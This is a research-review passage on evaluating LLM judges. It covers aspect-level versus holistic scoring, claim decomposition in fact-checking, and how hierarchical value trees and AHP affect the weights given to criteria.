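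An LLM judge can score several aspects and then give an overall verdict that doesn't follow from them. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, using Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 difficult requests from chatbot users. The judge compared a model's answer with a baseline model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. In the same response, it then gave an overall verdict on a five-step scale from "much better" to "much worse".

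Feuer and colleagues measured how much of the variation in overall verdicts the five aspect scores could explain. They tried a weighted sum of the scores and a more flexible formula that also used their squares and products. The flexible formula explained only two to four percentage points more of the variation, and the table shows how much it left unexplained.

| Judge | Unexplained variation in the overall verdict |
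|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

The judges may still have used their aspect scores despite these numbers. They were prompted to decide how much each aspect should count for each task, but the formula used the same weights for every task. For example, a judge might base its verdict only on correctness for half the tasks and only on style for the other half. If the two scores are uncorrelated and equally spread out, the best fixed-weight formula leaves 50% of the variation in verdicts unexplained, even though each verdict is fully determined by an aspect score.

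It is unclear how much this explains, because Feuer and colleagues also found rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of aspects. If correctness and style were that similar in individual judgments, the imaginary judge would leave only about 3.5% unexplained. But the correlations may come from rankings of whole models, not of individual answers. The earlier *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found less overlap in 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o. Correctness, completeness and style mostly rose and fell together, but conciseness was mostly separate and safety was nearly unrelated to the rest.

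Missing scores may have affected the DeepSeek result. When the software couldn't find a score in the judge's response, it recorded a tie. This happened for about 13% and 17% of DeepSeek's aspect scores in the two runs without reasoning. But about 60% remained unexplained for QwQ-32B in a run where fewer than 1% of its scores were missing, so missing scores can't be the main explanation for every judge.

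A follow-up paper, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), attributes such gaps mainly to weaknesses in the test's design. The design probably contributes, but the four judges differed enormously even with the same rubric and questions, so some of the gap must depend on the judge. All four are much older than today's leading models, which may follow their own aspect scores more closely.

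Zhu criticizes a different part of the 2025 paper, its use of Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of scores moves together. Feuer and colleagues found high values for most aspects. Zhu points out that a judge can raise alpha by repeating the same mistakes, so a higher value doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate judge. In Zhu's experiment, a closely related statistic was 0.522 for Claude's decisions and 0.523 for the correct answers. In simulations with Claude's overall error rate, that statistic ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality. Zhu's criticism doesn't affect the unexplained shares in the table, which come from a separate calculation.

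A large unexplained share could be useful. If the overall verdict reflects something that the five aspects miss, combining it with the aspect scores should improve accuracy, as the late intuitive rating did in Kahneman's army interviews. If the unexplained part is noise, an aggregator should give the verdict little or no weight. Telling these cases apart requires human verdicts on the same answers, because the unexplained shares are based only on the judge's own ratings.

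## Do LLM judges agree with people more when they score aspects separately?

Separate scoring makes LLM judges agree with people more on some tasks and less on others. The effect depends largely on whether the method splits quality into aspects, a text into factual claims, or an instruction into yes-or-no questions. It also depends on the rule that combines the answers and the standard used for the human scores.

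Early results favored scoring aspects separately. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) cites two successes from 2024. In Branch-Solve-Merge, by Saha and colleagues, a language model breaks an evaluation into sub-tasks. Lee and colleagues had a model split an essay rubric into narrower criteria, and a modified mean of the resulting scores did better on average than a single score. In *SCAN* (2025), the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1 as a judge rose from 56.9% to 61.3% when it used separate metrics. Adding a baseline answer for reference and a preliminary comparison that drew on several models raised it to 69.6%, so splitting by itself accounted for about a third of the improvement.

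The largest advantage comes from law. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) presents DeCE, which judges answers to legal questions against a gold answer that serves as the standard. DeCE scores precision by listing the answer's factual elements and checking each against the gold answer. It scores recall by turning the gold answer's requirements into criteria and checking whether the answer meets each one. Its scores correlated with experts' judgments at 0.78, compared with 0.35 for a judge that gave one score and 0.12 for traditional metrics. Those judgments came from four legal experts with at least ten years of experience, according to *Thomson* (2026), a later report by DeCE's developers.

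Yu and colleagues also tested evaluators that score several dimensions of quality, but these reached only 0.48, a modest gain over one overall score. Splitting alone therefore can't explain DeCE's success. DeCE also uses criteria specific to each question, and checking an answer for particular legal points is easier than rating its "completeness" in general.

### Following instructions

Huynh and colleagues compared overall and separate scoring on InfoBench, a collection of instructions and language models' responses to them. For 50 instructions with five responses each, three experts gave every response an overall score from 1 to 5. They also answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether both tables in a response have three columns. GPT-4o and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored the responses in the same two ways. A response's decomposed score is the share of its questions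 answered "yes". The table shows Kendall's tau between the judges' scores and the experts'.

| Judge and format | Experts' overall scores | Experts' yes-or-no answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one overall score | 0.536 | 0.541 |
| GPT-4o, one call per question | 0.474 | 0.464 |
| GPT-4o, all questions in one call | 0.340 | 0.167 |
| Llama, one overall score | 0.470 | 0.478 |
| Llama, one call per question | 0.421 | 0.445 |
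| Llama, all questions in one call | 0.183 | 0.166 |

The paper's comparisons of 0.167 with 0.536 for GPT-4o and 0.166 with 0.470 for Llama greatly exaggerate how much splitting lowers agreement. The low figures come from putting every question in one call, which pushed both models towards answering "yes" to everything, and the figures being compared measure agreement with different targets. When each question has its own call and the target is the experts' overall scores, splitting lowers agreement by 0.062 for GPT-4o and 0.049 for Llama. These gaps could be partly chance, since there were only 250 responses and no significance test between the two formats. But they widened when each prompt included three worked examples, with GPT-4o scoring 0.585 without splitting and 0.459 with it, and Llama 0.578 and 0.424.

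Part of the loss probably comes from the aggregator, the share of "yes" answers, which gives every question the same weight. Suppose an instruction asks for a four-line rhyming poem about autumn with a title. A poem about football that meets the three formal conditions would score 75%, although most readers would call it a failure. The experts' answers show the same problem. The paper reports both 0.534 and 0.551 for the agreement between their shares of "yes" and their own overall scores. So even a judge that copied every expert answer would agree with the overall scores no better than GPT-4o did when it gave a single score.

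The aggregator may not explain everything. GPT-4o's overall scores agreed with the experts' yes-or-no answers at 0.541, while its own yes-or-no answers agreed with them at 0.464. Equal weights shouldn't lower agreement here, because the experts' answers are weighted equally too. But the paper doesn't make clear whether the 0.464 was computed from overall shares of yes answers or from individual answers, so the gap is hard to interpret.

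The scoring format also helped the overall scores. Huynh and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, instead of using the number the judge wrote. If the model gives a 4 a probability of 60% and a 5 a probability of 40%, the score is 4.4. This gives a single score the fine gradations that splitting would otherwise provide. The holistic judge's scores in Liang and colleagues' retail-writing tests lacked these gradations, which may partly explain why splitting helped there.

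How much the experts agreed with each other made a bigger difference than the format. GPT-4o's overall scores reached a tau of 0.792 on the 26% of responses where all three experts gave the same overall score, and 0.220 on the 21% where no two experts agreed.

### Essays

Huynh and colleagues ran a similar comparison on three sets of school essays. One group of people had scored the essays overall, and another had scored aspects such as organization and word choice. The next table compares both formats with the human overall scores. Every prompt contains three example essays, and the LLM judge scores each aspect in a separate call.

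| Essay set | GPT-4o, overall | GPT-4o, aspects | Llama, overall | Llama, aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 0.387 | 0.401 | 0.571 | 0.470 |
| Set 4 | 0.687 | 0.682 | 0.699 | 0.707 |
| Set 6 | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.680 | 0.671 |

The two formats perform almost equally well, except that Llama does clearly worse with aspects on Set 1. The examples matter a lot on that set. Without them and without added context about the task, GPT-4o's aspect scores reached only 0.279.

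The aspect scores did this well despite a strict rule for combining them. One essay beats another only if it scores at least as high on every aspect and higher on at least one. An essay with 5, 5, 5, 5 and 3 does not beat an essay with 2, 2, 2, 2 and 4, because the second scores higher on the last aspect. Huynh and colleagues chose this rule to avoid inventing weights, and they describe the result as a lower bound on agreement.

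The rule works especially poorly on Set 1. One of its five aspects is "conventions", which covers spelling and grammar, but the people who gave the overall scores were told to ignore such errors. A better essay with a few more spelling mistakes therefore can't win under the rule, even though the human raters would have preferred it. A plain average would usually settle such cases sensibly, and it might well have put the aspect scores ahead.

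### One call per aspect or one call for all

A judge can also give each aspect its own score in a single call, with the whole rubric in view. Huynh and colleagues found that this usually lowered agreement on essays too, though by much less than on instructions. Sunkavalli's audit likewise found a smaller halo effect when each competency was scored in its own call.

Newer models seem to lose little agreement with people when they score all the criteria together. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine sets of texts with human scores, including chemistry answers, medical chatbot replies, dialogues and essays by language learners. Each judge gave 5,003 verdicts twice, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with a single call for all the criteria that applied to a text.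 The table shows the effect of switching to a single call.

| Judge | Accuracy on learner essays | Accuracy on the other eight sets | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +5.9 points | −0.5 points | −45% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +6.1 points | −0.7 points | −44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −1.5 points | +1.2 points | −19% |

Of the 27 comparisons (three judges on nine sets), only the two gains on learner essays were significant after correcting for the number of tests. The changes on the other eight sets are small enough to be due to chance.

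The gains on learner essays came partly from more lenient scoring. Luna placed the essays an average of 1.28 levels too low with separate calls and 1.05 levels too low with a single call. It still gave the correct level only about a fifth of the time. Its accuracy rose on syntax, vocabulary and phraseology but fell on cohesion, from 44.6% to 32.6%.

Changing the format changed many individual verdicts but had little effect on average accuracy. Luna's verdicts differed between the two formats on 24.3% of its judgments. Some of that is ordinary inconsistency, since repeating identical requests for a sample of the texts changed 13.8% of its verdicts. The two formats were also run eight days apart, so a change in the service could have contributed.

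On the two sets with only yes-or-no criteria, no judge's accuracy changed by more than 2.2 points, so the strong tendency to answer "yes" that affected GPT-4o and Llama apparently didn't recur. The newer models may be better at keeping criteria separate, but the prompts also differed, since these judges had to explain every verdict. This experiment didn't test overall scores, because the judges gave one verdict per criterion in both formats.

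### What a list of claims leaves out

Splitting can fail when a judge lists every claim in an answer and checks each one, because the list leaves out whatever the answer omits. This failure has little to do with random error or weights.

Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested this directly. The judge sees a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the reference supports the candidate fully, partly or not at all. A correct but incomplete candidate should count as partly supported. Zhang compared four prompts, each of which uses one call:

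- *Split the answer*: list the candidate's claims and check each against the reference.
- *Overall rubric*: judge correctness, completeness and unsupported detail together, without listing claims.
- *Split the reference*: list the reference's claims and check whether the candidate covers each.
- *Split both*: do both kinds of checking.

The questions came from three collections, with 200 questions and 400 candidate answers from each. ASQA questions are ambiguous and have several correct answers, depending on the reading. QAMPARI questions ask for lists. For both, half of the candidates are copies of the reference and the other half contain only the first half of the correct answers. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, so half of its candidates are copies of the reference and the other half are false.

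These are the results on ASQA. Zhang didn't run Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the two prompts that split the reference.

| Judge | Split the answer | Overall rubric | Split the reference | Split both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 81.0% | not run | not run |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% | 75.5% |

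Judges were 7.25 to 15.5 points less accurate when they split the answer than when they used the overall rubric. When they split the reference, they were 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate than with the rubric and used 28% to 29% more tokens. GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite, when splitting the answer, did little better than the 50% a judge would score by calling every candidate fully supported. GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of the incomplete candidates, and Gemini Flash Lite only 12.5%.

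One question asks when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gives 28 July 1923 for the bridge and 26 October 1928 for its arch, but the candidate answer gives only the 1923 date. When Claude Opus 4.6 split the candidate answer into claims, it found only one, confirmed it, and rated the answer fully supported. It identified the missing date both when it used the overall rubric and when it split the reference instead.

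On QAMPARI, the overall rubric again beat splitting the answer, by 1.75 to 7 points, and splitting the reference did about as well as the rubric. On TruthfulQA, however, splitting the answer was at least as accurate as the rubric for all four judges, and significantly better for Gemini Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A misconception contradicts the reference, and a judge can find the contradiction by checking the claims in the answer. One candidate answer was that you have to drive on the right, but according to the reference it depends on the country. Opus rejected this answer when it split the answer but called it partly supported under the rubric.

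Some of the rubric's advantage on ASQA may come from the form the judge had to fill in. The rubric prompt asks for a list of "unsupported or missing points", while the prompt that splits the answer has no place to record omissions. Zhang tested the rubric's instructions with the splitting prompt's form on 50 ASQA candidates. Opus scored 80%, close to its 78% with the splitting prompt and well below its 88% with the full rubric prompt. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, with 62%, 58% and 72%. The sample is small, but the results suggest that having no place for omissions lowers scores more than splitting the answer does. Telling the judge to consider completeness was not enough, since Opus still scored 78% when the splitting prompt asked for both accuracy and completeness.

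Splitting both the answer and the reference should in principle find omissions as well as contradictions, but on ASQA it did worse than splitting the reference alone and used about a third more tokens. DeCE also checks in both directions, but in two independent steps, which may avoid some of the confusion. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) instead has a model split a legal answer into individual assertions and then add an entry for each important point the answer omits. An answer with four correct assertions, one irrelevant assertion and four missing points has a precision of 4/5, a recall of 4/8 and an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 0.62. Without the added entries, the same answer would score 0.8.

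### Whose idea of a complete answer?

Zhang built the ASQA and QAMPARI labels by cutting correct answers in half, so the labels reward strict coverage of the reference. Splitting the reference checks for almost exactly that, so its high accuracy is unsurprising, as Zhang notes. Zhang also labeled 60 candidates by hand, 20 from each collection, to see what the results would be under a human reader's standard.

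The hand labels matched the constructed ones on 51 candidates. The other nine were all ASQA answers whose constructed label was "incomplete" but which Zhang considered fully supported. One of them correctly gives 6 December 1865 as the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment. The reference also says when Congress passed the amendment, which wasn't part of the question. The table shows how many of the 60 verdicts were correct under each set of labels.

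| Judge | Labels | Split the answer | Overall rubric | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | constructed | 53 | 55 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | by hand | 54 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | constructed | 49 | 50 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 | by hand | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | constructed | 48 | 50 | 55 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | by hand | 55 | 53 | 52 |

The looser standard reversed the order of the formats for every judge. Splitting the reference went from best to worst because it penalized answers for leaving out things nobody had asked about. But splitting the answer beat the rubric by only one or two verdicts, and the labels come from one person who may have seen the judges' verdicts first. The check is good evidence that the best format depends on the standard, but only weak evidence of which standard most people would apply.

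A further test used 100 answers that Claude models had written to ASQA questions, each paired with a shortened version. All three judges matched the labels more often with the overall rubric than with the answer split, by 7, 37 and 20 verdicts out of 200. With the reference split, the judges called most of the full answers incomplete. However, the labels are poor, because some of the full answers may really have been incomplete and a crude shortening method left 25 of the 100 "shortened" answers uncut.

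### Splitting claims in fact-checking

Fact-checking researchers have tested splitting the most, because many automated systems divide a text into small claims and verify each one. The usual argument for splitting is that a judge who reads a compound claim in one pass may overlook an error. *CREDENCE* (2026) explains that strong evidence for two parts of a claim can keep a judge from noticing that a third part is false.

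Whether splitting prevents this depends on how the system combines its verdicts. *CREDENCE* describes two rules. In one passage, the majority verdict decides, which would still accept a claim with two true parts and one false. In another, a single refuted part refutes the whole claim, which would catch the error. But the stricter rule also wrongly rejects more true texts as the number of parts grows. If a checker correctly accepts 95% of true parts, and its errors are independent, it will accept a true text with three parts 86% of the time and one with nine parts only 63% of the time.

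*MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small model for checking claims against documents, tested splitting with a strict rule of this kind. GPT-4's performance hardly changed, the results for specialized checkers were mixed, and the cost was two to four times as high.

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) investigated why such results are mixed. They used three splitting methods (VeriScore, Wice and FactScore) and several checkers of different strength. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a checker's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported texts. Guessing scores 50%.

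| Texts and checker | No splitting | VeriScore | Wice | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting helps weak checkers and tends to hurt strong ones. Simpler questions help a weak checker a lot, but a strong one can already handle the whole claim, so splitting mostly adds chances for error. VeriScore's splits were an exception, helping GPT-4o-mini by 2 points. A checker's strength also depends on the task. MiniCheck was much better than guessing on short Wikipedia claims, where splitting hurt it, but only slightly better on longer ChatGPT answers, where two of the three splitting methods helped.

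FactScore splits answers most finely, into nearly nine claims per ChatGPT answer compared with about five for the other methods, and it did worst on those answers with both checkers. The systems combined claim scores with a harmonic mean, which weights low scores heavily. If eight claims score 0.9 and one scores 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.81 but the harmonic mean is 0.48, just below the 0.5 needed to pass. One wrongly low score on a trivial claim can therefore make an accurate answer fail.

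Many of the errors came from poor splitting. According to one text, the success of the Russian Su-57 fighter jet will depend on factors such as its performance in combat. FactScore turned part of this into the claim "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which a checker can't verify because it omits what the factor affects. VeriScore left the sentence out entirely. When a language model reviewed FactScore's claims for such faults and revised them, accuracy on ChatGPT answers with GPT-4o-mini rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the result without splitting. A bad result for one way of splitting a text is therefore weak evidence against splitting in general. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) makes the related point that a fixed method struggles when some claims contain many more facts than others.

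Each part also needs its own evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting claims into smaller ones raised the F1 score by 0.063 on one dataset when each smaller claim came with evidence chosen for it. The gain disappeared when the checker received the same evidence for every smaller claim. On another dataset, adding the smaller claims without matching evidence lowered the score by 0.067.

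Splitting can also distract the model. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), a study of claims about numbers, yes-or-no sub-questions made the verdicts less accurate because some raised side issues, which the model's reasoning then followed. The sub-questions added little because reasoning through the whole claim several times already brought out its different aspects.

### When each approach works better

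Separate judgments have worked best when each one has something definite to check against, such as a legal requirement or a document relevant to the claim. They suit targets that punish individual errors, and also targets that reward completeness if the list of parts comes from what a good answer should contain and not from the answer itself. An overall judgment is safer when nobody has such a list, when the parts matter unequally and there are no human scores to learn the weights from, or when a strong judge can already handle the whole question. It is also usually cheaper, so a single score with a detailed rubric is a sensible baseline for any method that splits the evaluation into aspects.

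Newer models have replaced most of the judges in these experiments. The results on instruction following and school essays come from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and much of the fact-checking evidence comes from GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and small specialized models. Zhang's judges are more recent but also have successors. Only Rao and Callison-Burch tested models that were current in autumn 2026, and they compared separate calls with a single call only on fast, low-priced versions.

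If splitting mainly helps weak judges, its benefits should shrink as models improve. This decline seems likely where splitting only makes a question easier, but less likely where it specifies what the judge should look for. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate of Zhang's judges on ASQA, and it still gained 12.5 points from splitting the reference.

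## Is a hierarchy better than a flat list of aspects?

Two evaluation methods can use the same questions and still produce different winners because only one groups the aspects. Suppose an LLM judge scores two responses from 1 to 10 on accuracy and on three aspects of style.

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone | Concision | Tree, equal weights | Flat list, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
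| A | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6.5 | 7.25 |

The tree averages the three style scores and then averages the result with accuracy, so A wins. The flat list averages all four scores, so B wins.

The results differ only because accuracy has half the weight in the tree and a quarter in the flat list. A wins whenever accuracy's weight is above 3/7, or about 0.43. A flat list with weights of 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6 would give the same scores as the tree. So grouping is a way of choosing weights here, and it matters most when there are no human scores to learn better weights from.

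The tree's weights also depend on how the designer arranges the branches. If clarity moves up to the top level, beside accuracy and style, each of the three gets a third of the weight and B wins 7 to 6.33. Grouping keeps a subject from gaining weight just because the designer thought of many questions about it, but it doesn't keep a minor subject from gaining weight when the designer gives it its own branch.

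### Overlap, gates and context

The same property limits double counting, as it would have for the Denver police's bullets. If the designer adds "readability" and "smoothness", which largely repeat clarity, style's share of the weight rises from 3/4 to 5/6 on the flat list but stays at half in the tree. The tree limits double counting only if the overlapping aspects are in the same branch, and a language model that generates the tree may put them in different ones. Weights that account for correlations between scores can also reduce double counting, with or without a tree.

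A branch can also act as a gate that caps the total when the branch fails, which weights alone can't do. Suppose accuracy is a branch with separate scores for names, dates and claims, and an editor caps the total at 4 if the average of those scores is below 6. Response B averages 5 on accuracy, so its total drops from 6.5 to 4.

Putting gates on single aspects instead would have a different effect. A response with 9 for names, 9 for dates and 3 for claims averages 7, so it passes a gate on the branch but fails a rule that requires 6 on every aspect. Averaging within the branch lets strong aspects make up for a weak one before the gate applies. *Models of Tradeoffs in a Hierarchical Structure of Objectives* discusses other non-additive models that use a hierarchy to express trade-offs the models then in use could not.

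Finally, a parent aspect can clarify what a narrower one means. "Consistency" suggests agreement with the source when it falls under accuracy, and an even tone when it falls under style. A flat list can be just as clear if it defines each aspect in full.

### How people set weights in a tree

Decision analysts call these hierarchies value trees, and since the 1980s they have studied how a tree's shape affects the weights people choose. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) describes two procedures. In non-hierarchical weighting, a person weights all the lowest-level aspects together. In hierarchical weighting, the person weights the branches against each other, weights the aspects within each branch, and then multiplies the weights along each path down the tree. In theory, both procedures give the same weights.

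In practice, hierarchical and flat weighting produce different weights. Stillwell, von Winterfeldt and John (1987), in *Comparing Hierarchical and Nonhierarchical Weighting Methods for Eliciting Multiattribute Value Models*, had 37 non-experts use both procedures to compare nuclear power, coal, and a package of geothermal energy and conservation. The hierarchical weights were steeper, with higher ratios between large and small weights.

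Multiplying weights down the tree could produce this effect by itself. If someone never calls one thing more than twice as important as another, her largest weight in a flat list can be at most twice her smallest. In a tree with two branches of two aspects each, she can choose 2 to 1 at both levels, which gives final weights from 4/9 down to 1/9, a ratio of 4 to 1.

It is hard to say which weights are better. Stillwell and colleagues compared models built from the weights and ratings with people's holistic rankings of the three options. Groups that favored different options gave similar weights and fairly similar ratings, which produced a "common model". This model fitted the holistic judgments of the pro-conservation group best and generally conflicted with those of the pro-nuclear group. Stillwell and colleagues suspect that people gave socially desirable weights or ignored how much the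 options differed on each attribute, either of which would make stated weights a poor guide to people's real priorities.

### The splitting bias

*The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt, 1988) tested how adding detail to part of a tree affects the weight people give it. Participants weighted trees with the same three objectives, divided into three, four, five or six attributes. They gave significantly more weight to the parts with more detail. This *splitting bias* appeared with several weighting techniques, though it was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from holistic judgments. Weber and colleagues think the bias occurs because things that are spelled out come to mind more easily.

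Pöyhönen offers another explanation, arguing that people often choose numbers that show only the order of importance, and that the bias arises when a procedure rescales those numbers to add up to 1. Someone might give accuracy 100 points and style 90, so style gets 47% of the weight. If the designer replaces style with clarity and tone, the same person might give them 90 and 80, still working down in steps of ten. Clarity and tone together now get 63%, although the person's opinion of style hasn't changed.

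In her experiments, she found that the starting number also affects the weights. A person who starts by giving the least important of four attributes 10 points may choose 10, 20, 40 and 70. If the same person starts by giving the most important attribute 100 points, they may choose 100, 90, 80 and 70. The most important attribute gets 50% of the weight in the first case and 29% in the second.

However, the size of the splitting bias is uncertain for any one person. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, object that the early experiments drew conclusions about individuals from group averages. In one data set that Pöyhönen presents, people gave a branch an average weight of about 0.5 when they weighted it whole and 0.64 when they weighted its four parts, but one participant's weights barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.79. *Behavioral and procedural consequences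 of structural variation in value trees* (2001) reports that splitting an attribute can lower its weight as well as raise it, and can change which attributes rank highest.

### Starting from an equal split

Jacobi and Hobbs, in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, model these effects by assuming that people start with equal weights at each branching point and adjust them too little. This gives a way to estimate and correct for the bias.

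Suppose someone wants to give accuracy a weight of 0.6 but moves only halfway there from an equal split. On the flat list of four aspects, she starts at 0.25 and stops at 0.425, so response B wins by 6.73 to 6.70. With the tree, she starts at 0.5 and stops at 0.55, so A wins, as it would with the weights she wanted. For someone who wants all four aspects to count equally, the flat list gives accuracy the right weight of 0.25, while the tree leaves it at 0.375, halfway down from 0.5. If people adjust this way, the better structure is the one whose equal split is closer to the weights they want.

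Most of these experiments used students and invented decisions. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) looked for the same effects in 230 sets of weights from 61 real applications, mostly about water and energy. The hierarchies had 3 to 51 lowest-level objectives, and only five had branches of equal size.

Marttunen and colleagues conclude that a hierarchy's structure and content can substantially influence the weights. In particular, hierarchical weighting seems sensitive to branches of unequal size. An objective in a small branch shares that branch's weight with fewer others, so it tends to get more weight. In the example above, accuracy is alone in its branch, so it gets half the weight while each style aspect gets a sixth, which is a bias only if the designer didn't intend that difference.

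These cases can't show whether trees produce better weights than flat lists. Only one article reported using non-hierarchical weighting, and eight didn't make the procedure clear. Marttunen and colleagues chose cases for variety and included some they already knew, so the sample isn't random. More fundamentally, they point out that when two procedures give different weights, nobody can tell which weights reflect a person's true opinion.

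They found no evidence that people tend to give all objectives equal weights. This result doesn't rule out Jacobi and Hobbs's model, in which weights can be unequal but still closer together than the person wants.

One precaution they describe is to have people weight the main objectives before seeing the narrower ones. A designer could do the same with a language model by asking for branch weights in a prompt that doesn't list the aspects inside each branch.

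### The Analytic Hierarchy Process

The Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which Saaty set out in a 1980 book, is a widely used method for finding weights in a tree. People compare the items under each parent two at a time, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). The method treats these ratings as ratios, arranges them in a matrix, and uses its principal eigenvector as the weights. If the ratios are all consistent with one another, the weights reproduce them exactly. For example, if accuracy is rated twice as important as clarity, and clarity three times as important as tone, then consistency requires accuracy to be rated six times as important as tone. A "consistency ratio" measures how far the ratings are from being consistent.

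Grouping aspects has two practical advantages in AHP. First, it reduces the number of pairwise comparisons. A flat list of 25 aspects needs 300, but five branches of five need only 60. Second, it raises the maximum weight one aspect can get, which is limited by the comparison scale. According to Marttunen and colleagues, that maximum is 0.75 with four items and 0.5 with ten. Splitting ten aspects into two branches of five raises it to 0.62 (0.9 for the branch times 0.69 within it).

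The scale can also distort what people mean. In one of Pöyhönen's experiments, "strongly more important" stood for a ratio of 5 on the usual scale and 2.33 on an alternative one, but people chose the phrase about equally often on both. With two criteria, that choice gives the more important one a weight of 0.83 on the usual scale and 0.70 on the alternative. AHP doesn't remove the splitting bias either. In Alam, Islam and Biswal (1994), people used AHP to weight criteria for choosing a school, and more detailed criteria received more weight.

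The longest-running dispute about AHP concerns *rank reversal*, in which adding an option changes the order of the others. Suppose responses P and Q score 1 and 3 for accuracy, and 4 and 1 for style, with both aspects equally important. The classic version of AHP rescales the scores on each aspect to add up to 1, so P wins by 0.525 to 0.475. If an exact copy of P is added and the scores are rescaled, Q beats P by 0.356 to 0.322. Belton and Gear described this as a shortcoming in 1983, and Pöyhönen traces it to the rescaling. An editor who prefers P to Q has no reason to change her mind because a copy of P arrives, though a defender of AHP could argue that a quality is worth less when it is common, which may be true of some purchases. Scoring each response on a fixed scale, without rescaling across responses, avoids the problem.

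### Hierarchical methods for LLM judges

*Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) uses AHP to weight the criteria of LLM judges. The judge compares the criteria two at a time, and AHP turns its answers into weights. In the "fuzzy" version, each answer becomes a range, which is narrower when the judge reports more confidence. For example, if the range for an answer of 3 runs from 2 to 4, a confidence of 0.5 narrows it to 2.5 to 3.5.

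He and colleagues also propose DualJudge, which combines the AHP score with a direct overall score. The AHP score counts for more when the judge's comparisons are consistent. It gets all the weight at a consistency ratio of 0, and about half at 0.1.

The test used 620 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult comparisons in which one response is known to be better. Many of the comparisons come from mathematics, reasoning and programming. The table shows how often each judge preferred the better response with direct scoring and with DualJudge using ordinary AHP.

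| Judge | Direct, 1–10 scale | DualJudge, 1–10 scale | Direct, 1–5 scale | DualJudge, 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 69.8% | 77.0% | 71.8% | 78.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.8% | 82.1% | 75.0% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7% | 84.1% | 81.9% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 87.4% | 87.2% | 85.7% | 87.0% |

The gains are large for the weaker judges and close to zero for the strongest. He et al. write that both versions of AHP "consistently outperform direct scoring", but their results include exceptions. Ordinary AHP without the direct score did worse than direct scoring for Qwen3.5-9B on the ten-point scale (81.4%) and for Qwen3.5-35B on both scales. The fuzzy version also did worse for Qwen3.5-35B on the ten-point scale.

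Despite the method's name, these experiments don't test grouping, because all the criteria are on one level. They also lack a version with the same criteria and equal weights, so it is unclear whether the AHP comparisons helped. DualJudge also has the advantage of combining two judgments, so it would have been useful to compare it with an average of two direct scores. Ties between whole-number scores may also have hurt direct scoring, as they may have in the retail-writing tests.

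*Hierarchical Divide-and-Conquer for Fine-Grained Alignment in LLM-Based Medical Evaluation* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes HDCEval, a medical evaluator with two levels of aspects. Zheng and colleagues worked with doctors to define three main aspects: relevance to the patient's question, medical correctness, and expression. Each has three or four sub-aspects, such as factual accuracy under correctness, for a total of ten. Zheng and colleagues trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model for each main aspect, and that model scores all the sub-aspects under it.

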